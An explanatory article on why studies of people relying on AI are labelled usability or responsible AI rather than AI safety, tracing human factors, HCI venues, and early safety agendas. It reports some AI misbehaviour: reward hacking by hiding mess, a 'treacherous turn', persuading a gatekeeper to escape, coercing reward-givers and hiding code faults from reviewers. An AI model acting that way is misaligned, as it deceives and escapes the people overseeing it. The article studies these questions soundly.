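# Why human-AI interaction research is often filed as usability or present-day harm rather than AI safety

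## Human-computer interaction, AI safety and the labels in dispute

Human-computer interaction (HCI) research studies how people use computer systems and how to design them. AI safety, in its widest sense, is research to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. The two overlap when the harm depends on what a person does with an AI system, as when a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis or a programmer approves faulty code. HCI researchers study such cases, but other people often classify the results as product usability or responsible AI. Responsible AI is work on fairness, transparency, accountability and other effects of systems already in use, and many companies have a team with that name. Researchers who worry about extinction or loss of control often don't count these HCI studies as AI safety.

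HCI researchers define their field broadly. In *What is (H)CI*, Agarwal, Forghani and colleagues (2026) repeat the definition from SIGCHI, the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group for HCI. It covers the design, evaluation and implementation of interactive computing systems for human use, and the phenomena that surround them. Those phenomena can decide whether a system works at all. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of speech recognition, which designers had expected to make computers easier to use but the military flatly rejected. Later research showed that the designers had needed to know more about the users and the culture of the organisation.

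HCI drew on human factors, an older engineering discipline that studies the operators of aircraft, plants and other hazardous systems, with accident prevention as a main aim. A pilot has to use the machine and can kill people by making a mistake, whereas the people HCI researchers turned to from the 1960s to the 1990s could choose whether to use a personal computer, which made ease of use more important. With the spread of generative AI, many researchers have moved on to human-AI interaction, which covers how people work with AI systems, interpret them and keep control of them. One risk they study is overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong.

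### CHI, CSCW and FAccT

Writers often name these three ACM conferences together, but they publish different work.

CHI, the Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems, is the broadest HCI venue. SIGCHI has organised it every year since 1983. Bozzon, Kosch and colleagues (2026) report in *Papers Chairs' Welcome* that the 2026 meeting in Barcelona received 6,730 submissions, 34% more than in 2025, and accepted 1,702. The 2027 call, CHI's *Papers*, allows analysis or design work from any area of HCI, by universities or companies. CHI sets few limits, but its *Papers Review Process* lets the chairs reject a paper without review if it lacks context in the HCI literature. A safety laboratory that runs a sound experiment on people but cites only work on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) could be rejected on that ground.

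CSCW, the Conference on Computer-Supported Cooperative Work and Social Computing, covers groups, organisations, communities and networks. Its 2026 *Call for Papers* excludes research that mainly benefits individual users, including research on collaboration between a single user and any number of AI agents. Authors must also connect their results to earlier CSCW research. From 2027, CSCW sorts papers into five tracks: design and theory, mixed methods, qualitative, quantitative, and systems. Each track describes a method or a type of contribution, so a paper's track does not depend on the harm it deals with.

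FAccT, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, is an interdisciplinary conference where HCI researchers publish alongside lawyers, philosophers and social scientists. FAccT (2026) received a record 985 full submissions and accepted 325. Of the six focus areas authors can choose, "experiences and interactions", which includes HCI and systems with a human in the loop, accounted for 78 of the accepted papers, and evaluations of AI systems accounted for 115. The topics invited for 2027 include inappropriate reliance, overtrust and "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety", which treat an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. The organisers exclude work on "purely hypothetical concerns". They do invite foresight studies, but a paper about an imagined superintelligence with no tie to existing institutions would have little chance of acceptance.

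Studies of one hospital's diagnostic AI system could suit CHI, CSCW and FAccT. A laboratory experiment on how individual doctors respond to the system's advice would suit CHI or FAccT but fall outside CSCW's 2026 scope. An observational study of how a ward's doctors and nurses share the system would suit CSCW. An audit of whether the system errs more often for some patient groups would suit FAccT, even if no doctors took part.

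### Broad and narrow senses of AI safety

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish three conceptions of AI safety research. Under the Safety Conception, a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This broad definition covers biased hiring software as well as engineered pandemics. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harms from future systems. Under the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, and research belongs to it to the extent that it applies that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

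Catastrophic-risk safety is a clearer name for the narrow sense of AI safety, which covers work meant to prevent extinction, loss of control or mass-casualty harm from advanced AI. The safety community is the researchers, laboratories, institutes and funders who work on it.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who argue that the field should define AI safety broadly, note that the concept people think they are using can differ from the one they apply to actual cases. One of their examples is the Wikipedia article on AI safety, which opened with a definition covering accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then emphasized existential risk. They find that people often treat research on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal to AI safety or outside it, even though the broad definition includes it.

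The broad sense of AI safety also has limits. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out work on whether those who hold power over AI hold it legitimately, and work on systems that help people flourish, unless it also aims to reduce harm. Much ordinary HCI is excluded for the same reason. For example, a study of how to make a photo editor quicker to learn is correctly filed as usability research under any of the three conceptions. The dispute concerns studies of how people come to harm, or fail to prevent it, when they use AI.

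### How a study gets its label

No central body decides which studies count as AI safety, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini find no consensus on what should make a topic part of the field. Different people label a study at different times.

One label comes from the venue. Authors who submitted to CHI in 2026 named up to two of the sixteen subcommittees in CHI's *Selecting a Subcommittee*. None had "AI" or "safety" in its title, but one was called "User Experience and Usability". The Computational Interaction subcommittee listed *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* and two papers on clinical decisions among its examples, but its chairs warned that they would probably consider an empirical study of existing large language models (the systems behind chatbots) out of scope unless it advanced computational theory, models or interaction methods. An experiment with doctors and an off-the-shelf chatbot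 would have fit better in the Health subcommittee or the one for usability.

Readers classify a study by their own definition of AI safety. The wording of a funding call can matter as much. An applicant who studies how doctors use AI clearly fits a call for trustworthy medical software, but if the call is for research on loss of control, the applicant has to show a connection or look for funding elsewhere. Within a company, a product research, responsible AI or safety team might run the same experiment, and outsiders tend to label it according to the team that ran it.

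Literature surveyors commonly collect papers by searching for chosen words. *Finding the Right Reviewers* (Cox, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,379 different author keywords across the 6,730 papers submitted to CHI in 2026. With keywords this varied, the number of "safety" papers a survey finds depends heavily on its search terms. A survey that searches for "AI safety" may miss a paper that uses the terms "clinical decision support" and "trust".

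Cox and colleagues were trying to match papers to reviewers and found the old keywords poor at this. Authors had tagged 11.6% of submissions with "User Experience Design", which did little to help the chairs find people who could judge the work. Cox and colleagues propose describing each paper separately by its domain, its method, the people it concerns and its contribution, because these are different kinds of information. Their scheme does not define what counts as CHI research, and none of its four parts records how bad a harm would be or when it might occur.

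People who argue about the word "safety" tend to conflate four tests: the severity of the harm, its timing, the research method and the author's purpose. The Catastrophic Conception is based on severity and timing, the Engineering Conception on method, and the Safety Conception on purpose. Severity and timing need not go together. A terrorist could use an existing model to help plan a mass-casualty attack, while a future household robot might cause only minor damage, such as broken plates.

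### An invented experiment with doctors

In a hypothetical experiment, sixty doctors each read twenty patient files. For each file, the doctor writes down a diagnosis, sees one proposed by an AI system, and then gives a final answer. The proposal is right for fifteen of the files, and the researchers have planted a wrong one in the other five.

That gives 300 encounters with wrong advice (60 × 5). In 120 of them the doctor's final answer matches the wrong proposal, so the rate of overreliance is 40%. But in 30 of those 120, the doctor had already written the same wrong diagnosis before seeing the advice. The AI system changed the answer in 90 of the remaining 270 encounters, and this rate of one in three is the better estimate of the harm it caused. The fifteen correct proposals are included because without them, a doctor who rejected everything would look like a perfect judge of AI advice.

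The design and arithmetic would stay the same if sixty programmers each reviewed twenty code changes written by an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks in several steps on its own). They would judge each change before and after reading the agent's account of it, and five of the changes would contain a planted fault.

| Test | Doctors and AI diagnoses | Programmers and an AI agent's code |
|---|---|---|
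| Severity | One patient per mistake: serious, but not catastrophic | Anything from a broken web page to a hole in critical infrastructure |
| Timing | Possible today: a present-day harm | Possible today: a present-day harm |
| Method | Experiment with human participants: HCI | Experiment with human participants: HCI |
| Purpose | To prevent missed diagnoses: AI safety in the broad sense | The same, or to learn how to supervise stronger AI: catastrophic-risk safety |

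The entries for the doctors are less certain than they look. Severity depends largely on whether the reader judges mistakes individually or adds them up. If thousands of hospitals bought the same system, it could give the same wrong advice in all of them, and the total harm might be very large.

The harm the study examines is already possible. This helps the study meet FAccT's rule against hypothetical concerns, but it also puts the study at the edge of AI safety for people who define that field by future systems.

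Whether the study's method counts as AI safety depends on the definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, which describes AI safety as an area of machine learning research into unintended behaviour in machine learning systems. The doctors are not a machine learning system, so the study seems to fall outside this definition. Safety engineers, however, examine both a machine and the surroundings in which people use it, and they would recognise the experiment as a way to identify a hazard and estimate its likelihood. A strict test of method would also exclude some of the safety community's own literature. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the Engineering Conception leaves out theoretical arguments that advanced AI would seek power, as well as proposals to license large models.

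Purpose is the hardest to check, because readers mostly know it from what the authors write. The same 300 encounters could support a paper on preventing missed diagnoses or one on raising doctors' confidence so that hospitals will buy the system. Only the first is AI safety, even in the broad sense.

The study with programmers has the same method and timing as the experiment with doctors, but the safety community already has a category for it. Scalable oversight covers methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot easily check themselves. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a standard test of such methods, called sandwiching. Researchers pick a subject in which the AI system does better than its supervisors but worse than a group of experts, and the experts then judge how well the supervision worked. Code review can fit this pattern, and so can medicine, with junior doctors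 as supervisors and specialists as judges. The experiment with doctors would then also be a study of scalable oversight.

The cases still differ, because the diagnostic system only advises a doctor, who has to act on the advice, while an agent that writes code acts on its own. A safety researcher may fear that a future agent would deliberately hide a fault where reviewers seldom look. Randomly placed faults do not test for that. To study it, researchers would have to let an adversary choose where the faults go, and they could make the same change to the experiment with doctors.

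## From human factors to the first AI safety agendas, 1983–2020

### Operators of automatic machines

Human factors researchers studied how people supervise automatic machines long before AI safety had a name. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) set out the main difficulty, claiming that automation can add to the human operator's problems even though engineers introduce it to remove them. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

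Bainbridge begins with designers who see the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the operator's job. Designers make mistakes too, and she believed that their errors could be a major source of operating problems. She gave no figures, because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish. The operator is still left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate. These may not add up to a sensible job, and designers may give little thought to supporting the person who does them.

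Two tasks usually remain: watching the automatic system, and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. A former expert who has spent years watching the controls may perform like the beginner. Bainbridge adds that a takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

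The operator also needs to know the plant. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching does not replace. In the early 1980s, many of the people monitoring automated plants were former manual operators, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants depended on skills that later generations could not be expected to have. Operators need to know the current state of the process too. Manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for it, whereas someone who has to step in quickly after an alarm has much less information.

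Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is faulty. Plants sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

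A more serious irony applies to anyone who supervises a system that outperforms them. Engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working well. If the computer decides faster and by more exact criteria than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. But if the engineers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for that judgement. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The safety community later named a similar problem scalable oversight.

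Bainbridge argued that if operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a speed they can follow, even where another method would be technically more efficient. She also recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is out of control. Operators should run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on simulators. Some failures, such as those in certain nuclear reactors, unfold within seconds and need a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concluded, they should not build the plant.

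Bainbridge worried that a display that makes the plant's state obvious, as most interface designers want, might teach the operator less about how the plant works and leave them worse prepared for an emergency. Research on memory suggested that people remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning. She presented this worry as speculation. Her paper reported no experiment of her own, and drew on other people's studies and on anecdotes, such as one about a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched it to manual. Nearly thirty years later, *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields that depend on technology to identify where the ironies Bainbridge had described persisted.

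In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the field a vocabulary for what can go wrong. They define use as an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, often because of false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for human performance, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. Designers and managers may therefore be partly responsible for an operator's overreliance.

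They trace many false alarms to designers who ignore how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of every 1,000, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds in 1% of the hours without one. Over 100,000 hours, the alarm catches 99 of the 100 faults but also sounds in 999 hours when nothing is wrong. Only about one alarm in eleven is real, so an operator who ignores the alarm will usually be right but will miss the real faults.

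Institutions concerned with accidents took up this vocabulary. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, applied the concepts of misuse and disuse. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors standard, cites Parasuraman and Riley for its definition of automation. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. It warns that poor partnerships between people and automation will become "increasingly costly and catastrophic". In this literature, studies of how far operators trust machines were safety research.

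In the AI safety community, "misuse" now usually means deliberately causing harm with an AI system, for example by using it to plan an attack. Parasuraman and Riley used the word for a well-intentioned operator trusting the machine too much.

### Users who could choose

The Human Factors Society co-sponsored only the first CHI conference, in 1983, and human factors researchers soon disappeared from CHI's programme committee. Cognitive psychologists from industry dominated that first meeting. In the same year Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell published *The Psychology of Human-Computer Interaction*, which became a founding text of the field. "The user is not an operator," they wrote, because the user communicates with the computer rather than operating it.

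*The Three Paradigms of HCI* (Harrison, Tatar and Sengers, 2007) describes the field's history through its changing metaphors for interaction. The earliest came from engineering and human factors, and treated a person and a machine as two parts to fit together. Researchers with this view valued reducing errors, and worked by finding specific problems and fixing them. Their work had grown out of concern about whether pilots could use complicated controls without error, including under stress.

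The next metaphor came from cognitive science and treated mind and computer as information processors. Researchers asked how accurately and efficiently information passes between the two, and they preferred controlled experiments. A later group held that the meaning of an interaction depends on the situation, and asked whose values a system supports, who pays for it and who makes the design decisions. Harrison and colleagues call these three approaches paradigms and say they can coexist.

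Their example is a cockpit warning system from the 1960s, in which recorded voices told US Air Force pilots to turn, climb or dive. Every pilot and controller was a man at the time, so the designers used a woman's voice to make the warning stand out. This worked until women became pilots and controllers. It was a practical fix in the human factors tradition. A cognitive scientist might classify voices by response time and mental load. A researcher interested in meaning would ask about the designers' reputed choice of a seductive voice and the assumption that a cockpit is a male space.

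All of these researchers wanted pilots to get their warning in time, but CHI papers usually dealt with less dangerous work. Users of text editors and office software lose time when a design is bad, and Harrison and colleagues found that CHI's reviewers mainly recognised measures of effectiveness and efficiency. Of the 151 long and short papers at CHI 2006, they counted at least 90 that reported quantified results and 30 that fitted the paradigm of situated meaning. The counts are rough, and Harrison and colleagues wanted CHI to accept more work on situated meaning, but their account helps to explain the usability label. A researcher can record speed and errors the same way whether the task is formatting a letter or shutting down a reactor, and those measures don't show how much damage an error would do.

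The difference in stakes is visible in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), a debate about how much control users should give up. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the effect at once and can reverse each step. His central concern was responsibility, and he argued that people who understand the display and feel in control can take responsibility for their decisions. Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, defended software agents, programs that learn a user's preferences, take the initiative and keep working while the user does other things. She argued that untrained users faced more information and more tasks than they could handle, and would have to delegate.

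Most of their examples were harmless. Shneiderman showed a display for choosing among thousands of films. One of Maes's agents could sell a second-hand CD for its owner, starting at $12 and going no lower than $9, so bad bargaining would lose the owner a few dollars. Some uses were serious, such as Shneiderman's display of case histories for Maryland's juvenile justice department, which mentioned suicide risk on its overview screen. Neither speaker based their argument on preventing accidents.

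Maes partly agreed with the objection that agents make their users dumb, since people who never repair their cars do not learn how. She saw no problem as long as an agent or a mechanic was always available. Her argument does not cover Bainbridge's operators, who need their skill when the automatic system has stopped working.

By the end of their opening exchange, Maes and Shneiderman were closer than the debate's title suggests. Maes agreed that users must understand an agent and never feel out of control, and Shneiderman said that her last slide might have been his own. Both spoke of users feeling in control, but that feeling is a weak test of safety, since the crew of the Royal Majesty presumably felt in control for most of the 24 hours.

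### What Yudkowsky and Bostrom asked

Early writers on catastrophic risk from AI started from a different problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" in 2008. He asked whether people could build an AI whose goals would remain good for humanity even after it became far more intelligent than humans, possibly by improving itself.

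In Yudkowsky's chapter, people appear mostly as designers who misjudge what they are making. He warns that they expect any mind to resemble a human one and have human motives. He also retells a story, which may be a legend, about a neural network trained to recognise camouflaged tanks. It did well in tests but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographs with tanks had been taken in different weather from those without. Yudkowsky worried about a system that looks right to its makers and later fails. If its intelligence grew quickly enough, an operator would have little chance to correct it.

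*Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, gave overseers a larger role. Bostrom separates two problems of delegation. The first is between a project's sponsors and the developers they employ, and ordinary management can deal with it. The second, which he calls the control problem, is between the developers and the superintelligent system they build. Developers can try to limit what the system can do, for example by confining it to a sealed computer, or try to shape its goals.

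Bostrom distrusts arrangements that depend on a human guard, because a superintelligent system in a sealed computer could persuade its gatekeeper to let it out. He also describes a "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well while it is weak, because good behaviour serves its aims, and stops once it is strong enough to resist correction. In that case the overseer could learn very little from a long record of good behaviour.

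The operators in Bainbridge's account fail because they are tired, out of practice or unable to follow the machine. Bostrom's overseers may have all of these weaknesses and, unlike Bainbridge's operators, also face a system that exploits them. A clearer display would help an operator in a chemical plant, but a deceptive system could use the same display to mislead its overseers.

Whether experiments with pilots or doctors matter for catastrophic risk depends in part on how soon this difference takes effect. If a system passes quickly from harmless to uncontrollable, as Yudkowsky feared, these experiments describe a stage that hardly matters. If people have to supervise many imperfect systems for years, the supervisors' ordinary failures may determine whether anyone notices a dangerous system. Neither writer ran experiments on overseers. Both wrote about systems that did not exist and looked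 for solutions mainly in the design of the AI.

### The name "AI safety"

David Krueger is an AI researcher and was a founding research director at the UK's AI Security Institute, originally the AI Safety Institute. In his insider's account, *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he says that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. In his view, they were trying to legitimise their concern by widening it to include problems such as "making self-driving cars not crash".

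As "AI safety" came to cover more, people began to divide it into short-term and long-term safety. They put AI ethics, including work on fairness, accountability and transparency, under short-term safety alongside self-driving cars. Krueger says that these were almost entirely separate fields. He also objects that the terms implied existential risk was far off. Some people concerned with extinction began to use "AI alignment" for the problem of keeping a superintelligent system from going rogue. Later, "AI existential safety" became popular as a way to resist the dilution of "AI safety". Krueger thinks "AI safety" is now often used again as shorthand for the existential concern.

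This is one participant's memory. Krueger presents the motive as his own reading and quotes nobody who made the choice. The phrase is also older than 2015, since the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wrote about "AI safety engineering" in 2011. But if Krueger is right, the broad definition of AI safety began partly as a way to win acceptance for the narrow concern. That would help explain why, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini found, people define the field broadly and then treat bias or privacy as marginal to it.

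### Five concrete problems

Krueger's example of the wider label is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by the poor design of real AI systems. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot.

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way across the room.
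- Reward hacking: the designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its vision or covers the mess up.
- Scalable oversight: the designers cannot afford to inspect its work closely every time, so it must learn from limited checks.
- Safe exploration: it should try out new ways of mopping without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

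Scalable oversight is the only one of the problems in which a person supervises the robot. In Amodei and colleagues' ideal test, a user spends several hours examining the result and then reports how satisfied they are. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the designers use quicker substitutes, such as checking whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The technical problem is to make good use of a few slow judgements and many quick ones. Amodei and colleagues propose, among other methods, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the system learns by trial and error but receives its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts.

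"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats the human as a scarce source of good judgements. Bainbridge's concerns have no obvious place in this setup, since the system receives a number, and the theory leaves out whether the person was bored or had forgotten how to clean an office. The paper does note that a capable agent might have an incentive to coerce or harm a person who is part of the process that produces its reward. Otherwise it treats careful human judgement as reliable. Later experiments on overreliance, in which people gave wrong judgements even with time to think, called that assumption into question.

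Near the end of the paper, Amodei and colleagues briefly discuss fairness, privacy, security, abuse, transparency and policy, which they describe as related to accidents and already being studied by others. They do not dismiss these subjects, but readers who took the five problems as a definition of the field could easily conclude that the other subjects belonged elsewhere.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, presented at a 2020 workshop, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe examined how well the existing AI safety vocabulary described real incidents. They found that it captured a range of the problems, but that a fuller explanation needed a sociotechnical view. Their small set of cases can show that the vocabulary leaves something out, but not how often.

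In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her several seconds earlier but kept changing its classification of her, which fits the idea of distributional shift fairly well. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Uber for weak supervision of its drivers and for lacking measures against automation complacency, the human factors term for a person's loss of vigilance while monitoring an automated system. Bainbridge had explained in 1983 why someone in that driver's seat would stop watching, but none of the five problems concerns the driver's attention.

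### FAccT and the design guidelines of 2019

Fairness researchers were building their own institutions in the same years. Workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning had run since 2014, and in February 2018 the community held its first full conference, later named FAccT, at New York University. *Gender Shades*, a paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented there, tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. People were already using these products, and anyone could measure the harm. This early focus on measurable harm fits the conference's later rule against hypothetical concerns.

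Meanwhile, HCI researchers in large companies were writing advice for product designers. Saleema Amershi and colleagues published *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* at CHI in 2019. Amershi and most of her co-authors worked at Microsoft, many in its research division. They collected more than 150 recommendations from earlier publications and from industry, and reduced them to 18 guidelines. The guidelines cover first use, ordinary interaction, moments when the system is wrong, and changes over time. Amershi and her colleagues advised designers to make clear what the system can do and how well, let people correct it easily, and have it do less when it is unsure what the user wants.

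Amershi and colleagues tested the guidelines by asking 49 design practitioners to apply them to 20 widely used products, including navigation apps, voice assistants and music recommenders. The practitioners looked for cases where a product followed or broke a guideline, and reported whether the guideline was clear and relevant. The method adapts heuristic evaluation, a standard usability technique in which reviewers check an interface against a list of principles. It can show that designers understand the guidelines and are able to apply them to many kinds of product. The study did not measure whether following the guidelines reduced overreliance or prevented harm.

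In the same year, Google released its *People + AI Guidebook*, written by its People + AI Research (PAIR) team, which studies and designs the ways people interact with AI. The guidebook has chapters on user needs, data, mental models (what users believe about how a system works), trust, control and errors. It advises designers to help users trust a system to the right degree, the aim Lee and See had set for automation in 2004.

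Much of this advice addresses the hazards that human factors researchers had described. Telling users how often a product errs, for example, discourages what Parasuraman and Riley called misuse. Yet the advice came from HCI research and design teams, who wrote for people who make consumer products and tested it by usability methods. The usability label was accurate, but it made the connection with accident prevention easy to miss. Shneiderman drew that connection in 2020, in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence: Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy*. He argued that designers can combine high automation with high human control, where older scales had treated more of one as less of the other.

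### Early exceptions

A few people who worked on catastrophic risk did ask for research on human beings. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* in February 2019. A common plan for alignment is to have AI systems learn human values from people's answers to questions. Irving and Askell argued that these answers are unreliable because people have biases, lack knowledge and reason badly about some subjects, so developers need to know under what conditions people answer well.

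Irving and Askell's main example is debate, a proposed method of scalable oversight. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges which is right, on the theory that it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one. Whether that holds depends on the judge. The language models of 2019 were too weak to debate difficult questions, so Irving and Askell suggested using people in all the roles. Two debaters who know a subject argue in front of a judge who does not, and the experimenters measure how often the judge reaches the correct answer. These experiments require no machine learning, and to run them Irving and Askell wanted people who understood human cognition and knew how to design rigorous experiments.

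Irving and Askell wanted to improve the judgements that train and check future systems, while most HCI researchers wanted to improve the user's immediate decision. Irving and Askell also called for social scientists in general, who only partly overlap with HCI researchers.

Andrew Critch, then at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and David Krueger went further in connecting the two literatures in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). They knew of no earlier technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. One of their explanations is that most work relevant to existential safety also applies to smaller problems, and researchers tend to describe it by those applications because they are concrete. This supports Krueger's later account of the label, but it isn't independent evidence because he co-wrote ARCHES.

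Critch and Krueger relate present and future risks in three claims. First, AI systems deployed in 2020 did not pose existential risks. Second, those systems did pose ordinary safety problems, such as deaths caused by autonomous vehicles, whose solutions might carry over to more powerful systems. Third, they raised problems of fairness, accountability and transparency, many of which involved no direct physical danger and so were "not often considered AI safety problems". Critch and Krueger argue that these problems could become matters of existential safety if AI gained much more influence over the world, just as badly governed human institutions can endanger the public.

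They also warn that a technique which works on present systems but fails on stronger ones could give people a false sense of security. This warning applies to HCI as much as to engineering.

Several of Critch and Krueger's 29 research directions would have been familiar to CHI researchers, including transparency and explainability, calibrated confidence reports, AI-assisted deliberation, models of human cognition, and ways to shut a system down or hand over control. Twelve deal with a single person or organisation delegating to a single AI system. Critch and Krueger also list human enfeeblement, in which people lose abilities as they hand more work to machines, among the social conditions that could make catastrophe more likely. Bainbridge had described the same loss in the operators of a single plant.

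"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" discusses possible harmful side effects of every research direction it covers. It justifies this with a 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and colleagues, several of them HCI researchers, that peer reviewers should require computer scientists to discuss the negative as well as the positive effects of their work. Hecht and colleagues compared the existing practice to medical researchers writing only about a treatment's benefits. An agenda for existential safety thus took part of its method from people whose own research was usually labeled as something else.

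Critch and Krueger declined to rank their research directions, but Critch published his own ranking in November 2020, in the post *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He scored each area on how much it could help with existential safety, how much researchers would learn by working in it, and how neglected it was. He rated accountability in machine learning among the most helpful areas. He also placed human-robot interaction and fairness well above preference learning, in which systems infer what people want, and robustness to unfamiliar data, although both had a firmer place in the existing safety agendas. He based the scores on his own judgement rather than data.

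His reasons mostly concern how each field would affect researchers and companies, and have little to do with particular findings. He thought human-robot interaction, in which he included machines other than physical robots, would make more AI researchers think regularly about real people, with their wishes and vulnerabilities, though he cautioned that the same research can teach people to build machines that deceive. He expected fairness research to get researchers used to thinking about society as a whole and about unfair uses of power. Accountability mattered to him because outsiders could see little of what technology companies were doing, and he wanted the principle of holding companies responsible to be well established before they built more dangerous systems. He rated preference learning lower because he expected companies to use it mainly to model customers and sell them things.

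Critch therefore valued these fields mostly for their effect on researchers and institutions. A reader could accept all his reasons and still classify an individual experiment on how people use AI advice as usability research.

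## Experiments on people relying on AI, and the labels they received, 2019–2024

Between 2019 and 2024, HCI researchers and alignment researchers ran experiments on nearly the same question, whether a person can tell when an AI system is wrong. The HCI researchers published theirs as studies of explanations, trust and decision support, while the alignment researchers called theirs scalable oversight and published them as AI safety.

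### Explanations that persuade

Many researchers had hoped that explanations would help people notice when an AI's advice was bad, and several experiments seemed to support them. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020; presented at CHI 2021) found a flaw in those experiments. In the eight studies it tabulated, the AI was better at the task than the people were. Explanations had raised people's accuracy, but the AI alone still did better than the person and AI together. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1%, the AI 87.0% and the team 74.6%.

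Bansal and colleagues therefore matched the AI's accuracy to that of an average person. They used three tasks, which were judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, while unaided people had scored 85% to 87% in trials. On the law school questions, the AI scored 65% and people scored 67%. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. Some people worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score, and the rest also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review. On the review tasks, a bonus for scoring above 90% gave people a reason to do more than copy the AI.

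People who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score did better than both the AI alone and unaided people. On the beer reviews they reached 89% accuracy, against 84% for the AI and 82% for unaided people. Adding explanations brought no measurable improvement, because they made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. On two of the three tasks, people who saw explanations did worse when the AI was wrong than people who saw only its confidence score. The exception was the book reviews, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes there were obvious enough to teach people to distrust it.

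As a remedy, the researchers also tried having the interface give arguments for the AI's second choice as well as its first when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less with the uncertain advice, but their final accuracy did not rise significantly.

Bansal and colleagues had motives that a safety researcher would recognize. They wrote that letting an AI act alone in high-stakes fields can be too risky, and they worried about explanations that only reassure doctors into agreeing with the AI. However, the participants were online workers who mostly judged beer and book reviews, and the team warned that the results might not apply to experts making dangerous decisions.

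### Interfaces that make people think first

In *To Trust or to Think* (CSCW 2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried to reduce overreliance on AI by changing the interface. They suspected that people rarely study each of the AI's explanations and instead form a general impression of how competent it is. Their remedy, which they call cognitive forcing functions, came from medicine, where a checklist or compulsory pause can interrupt a doctor's snap judgement.

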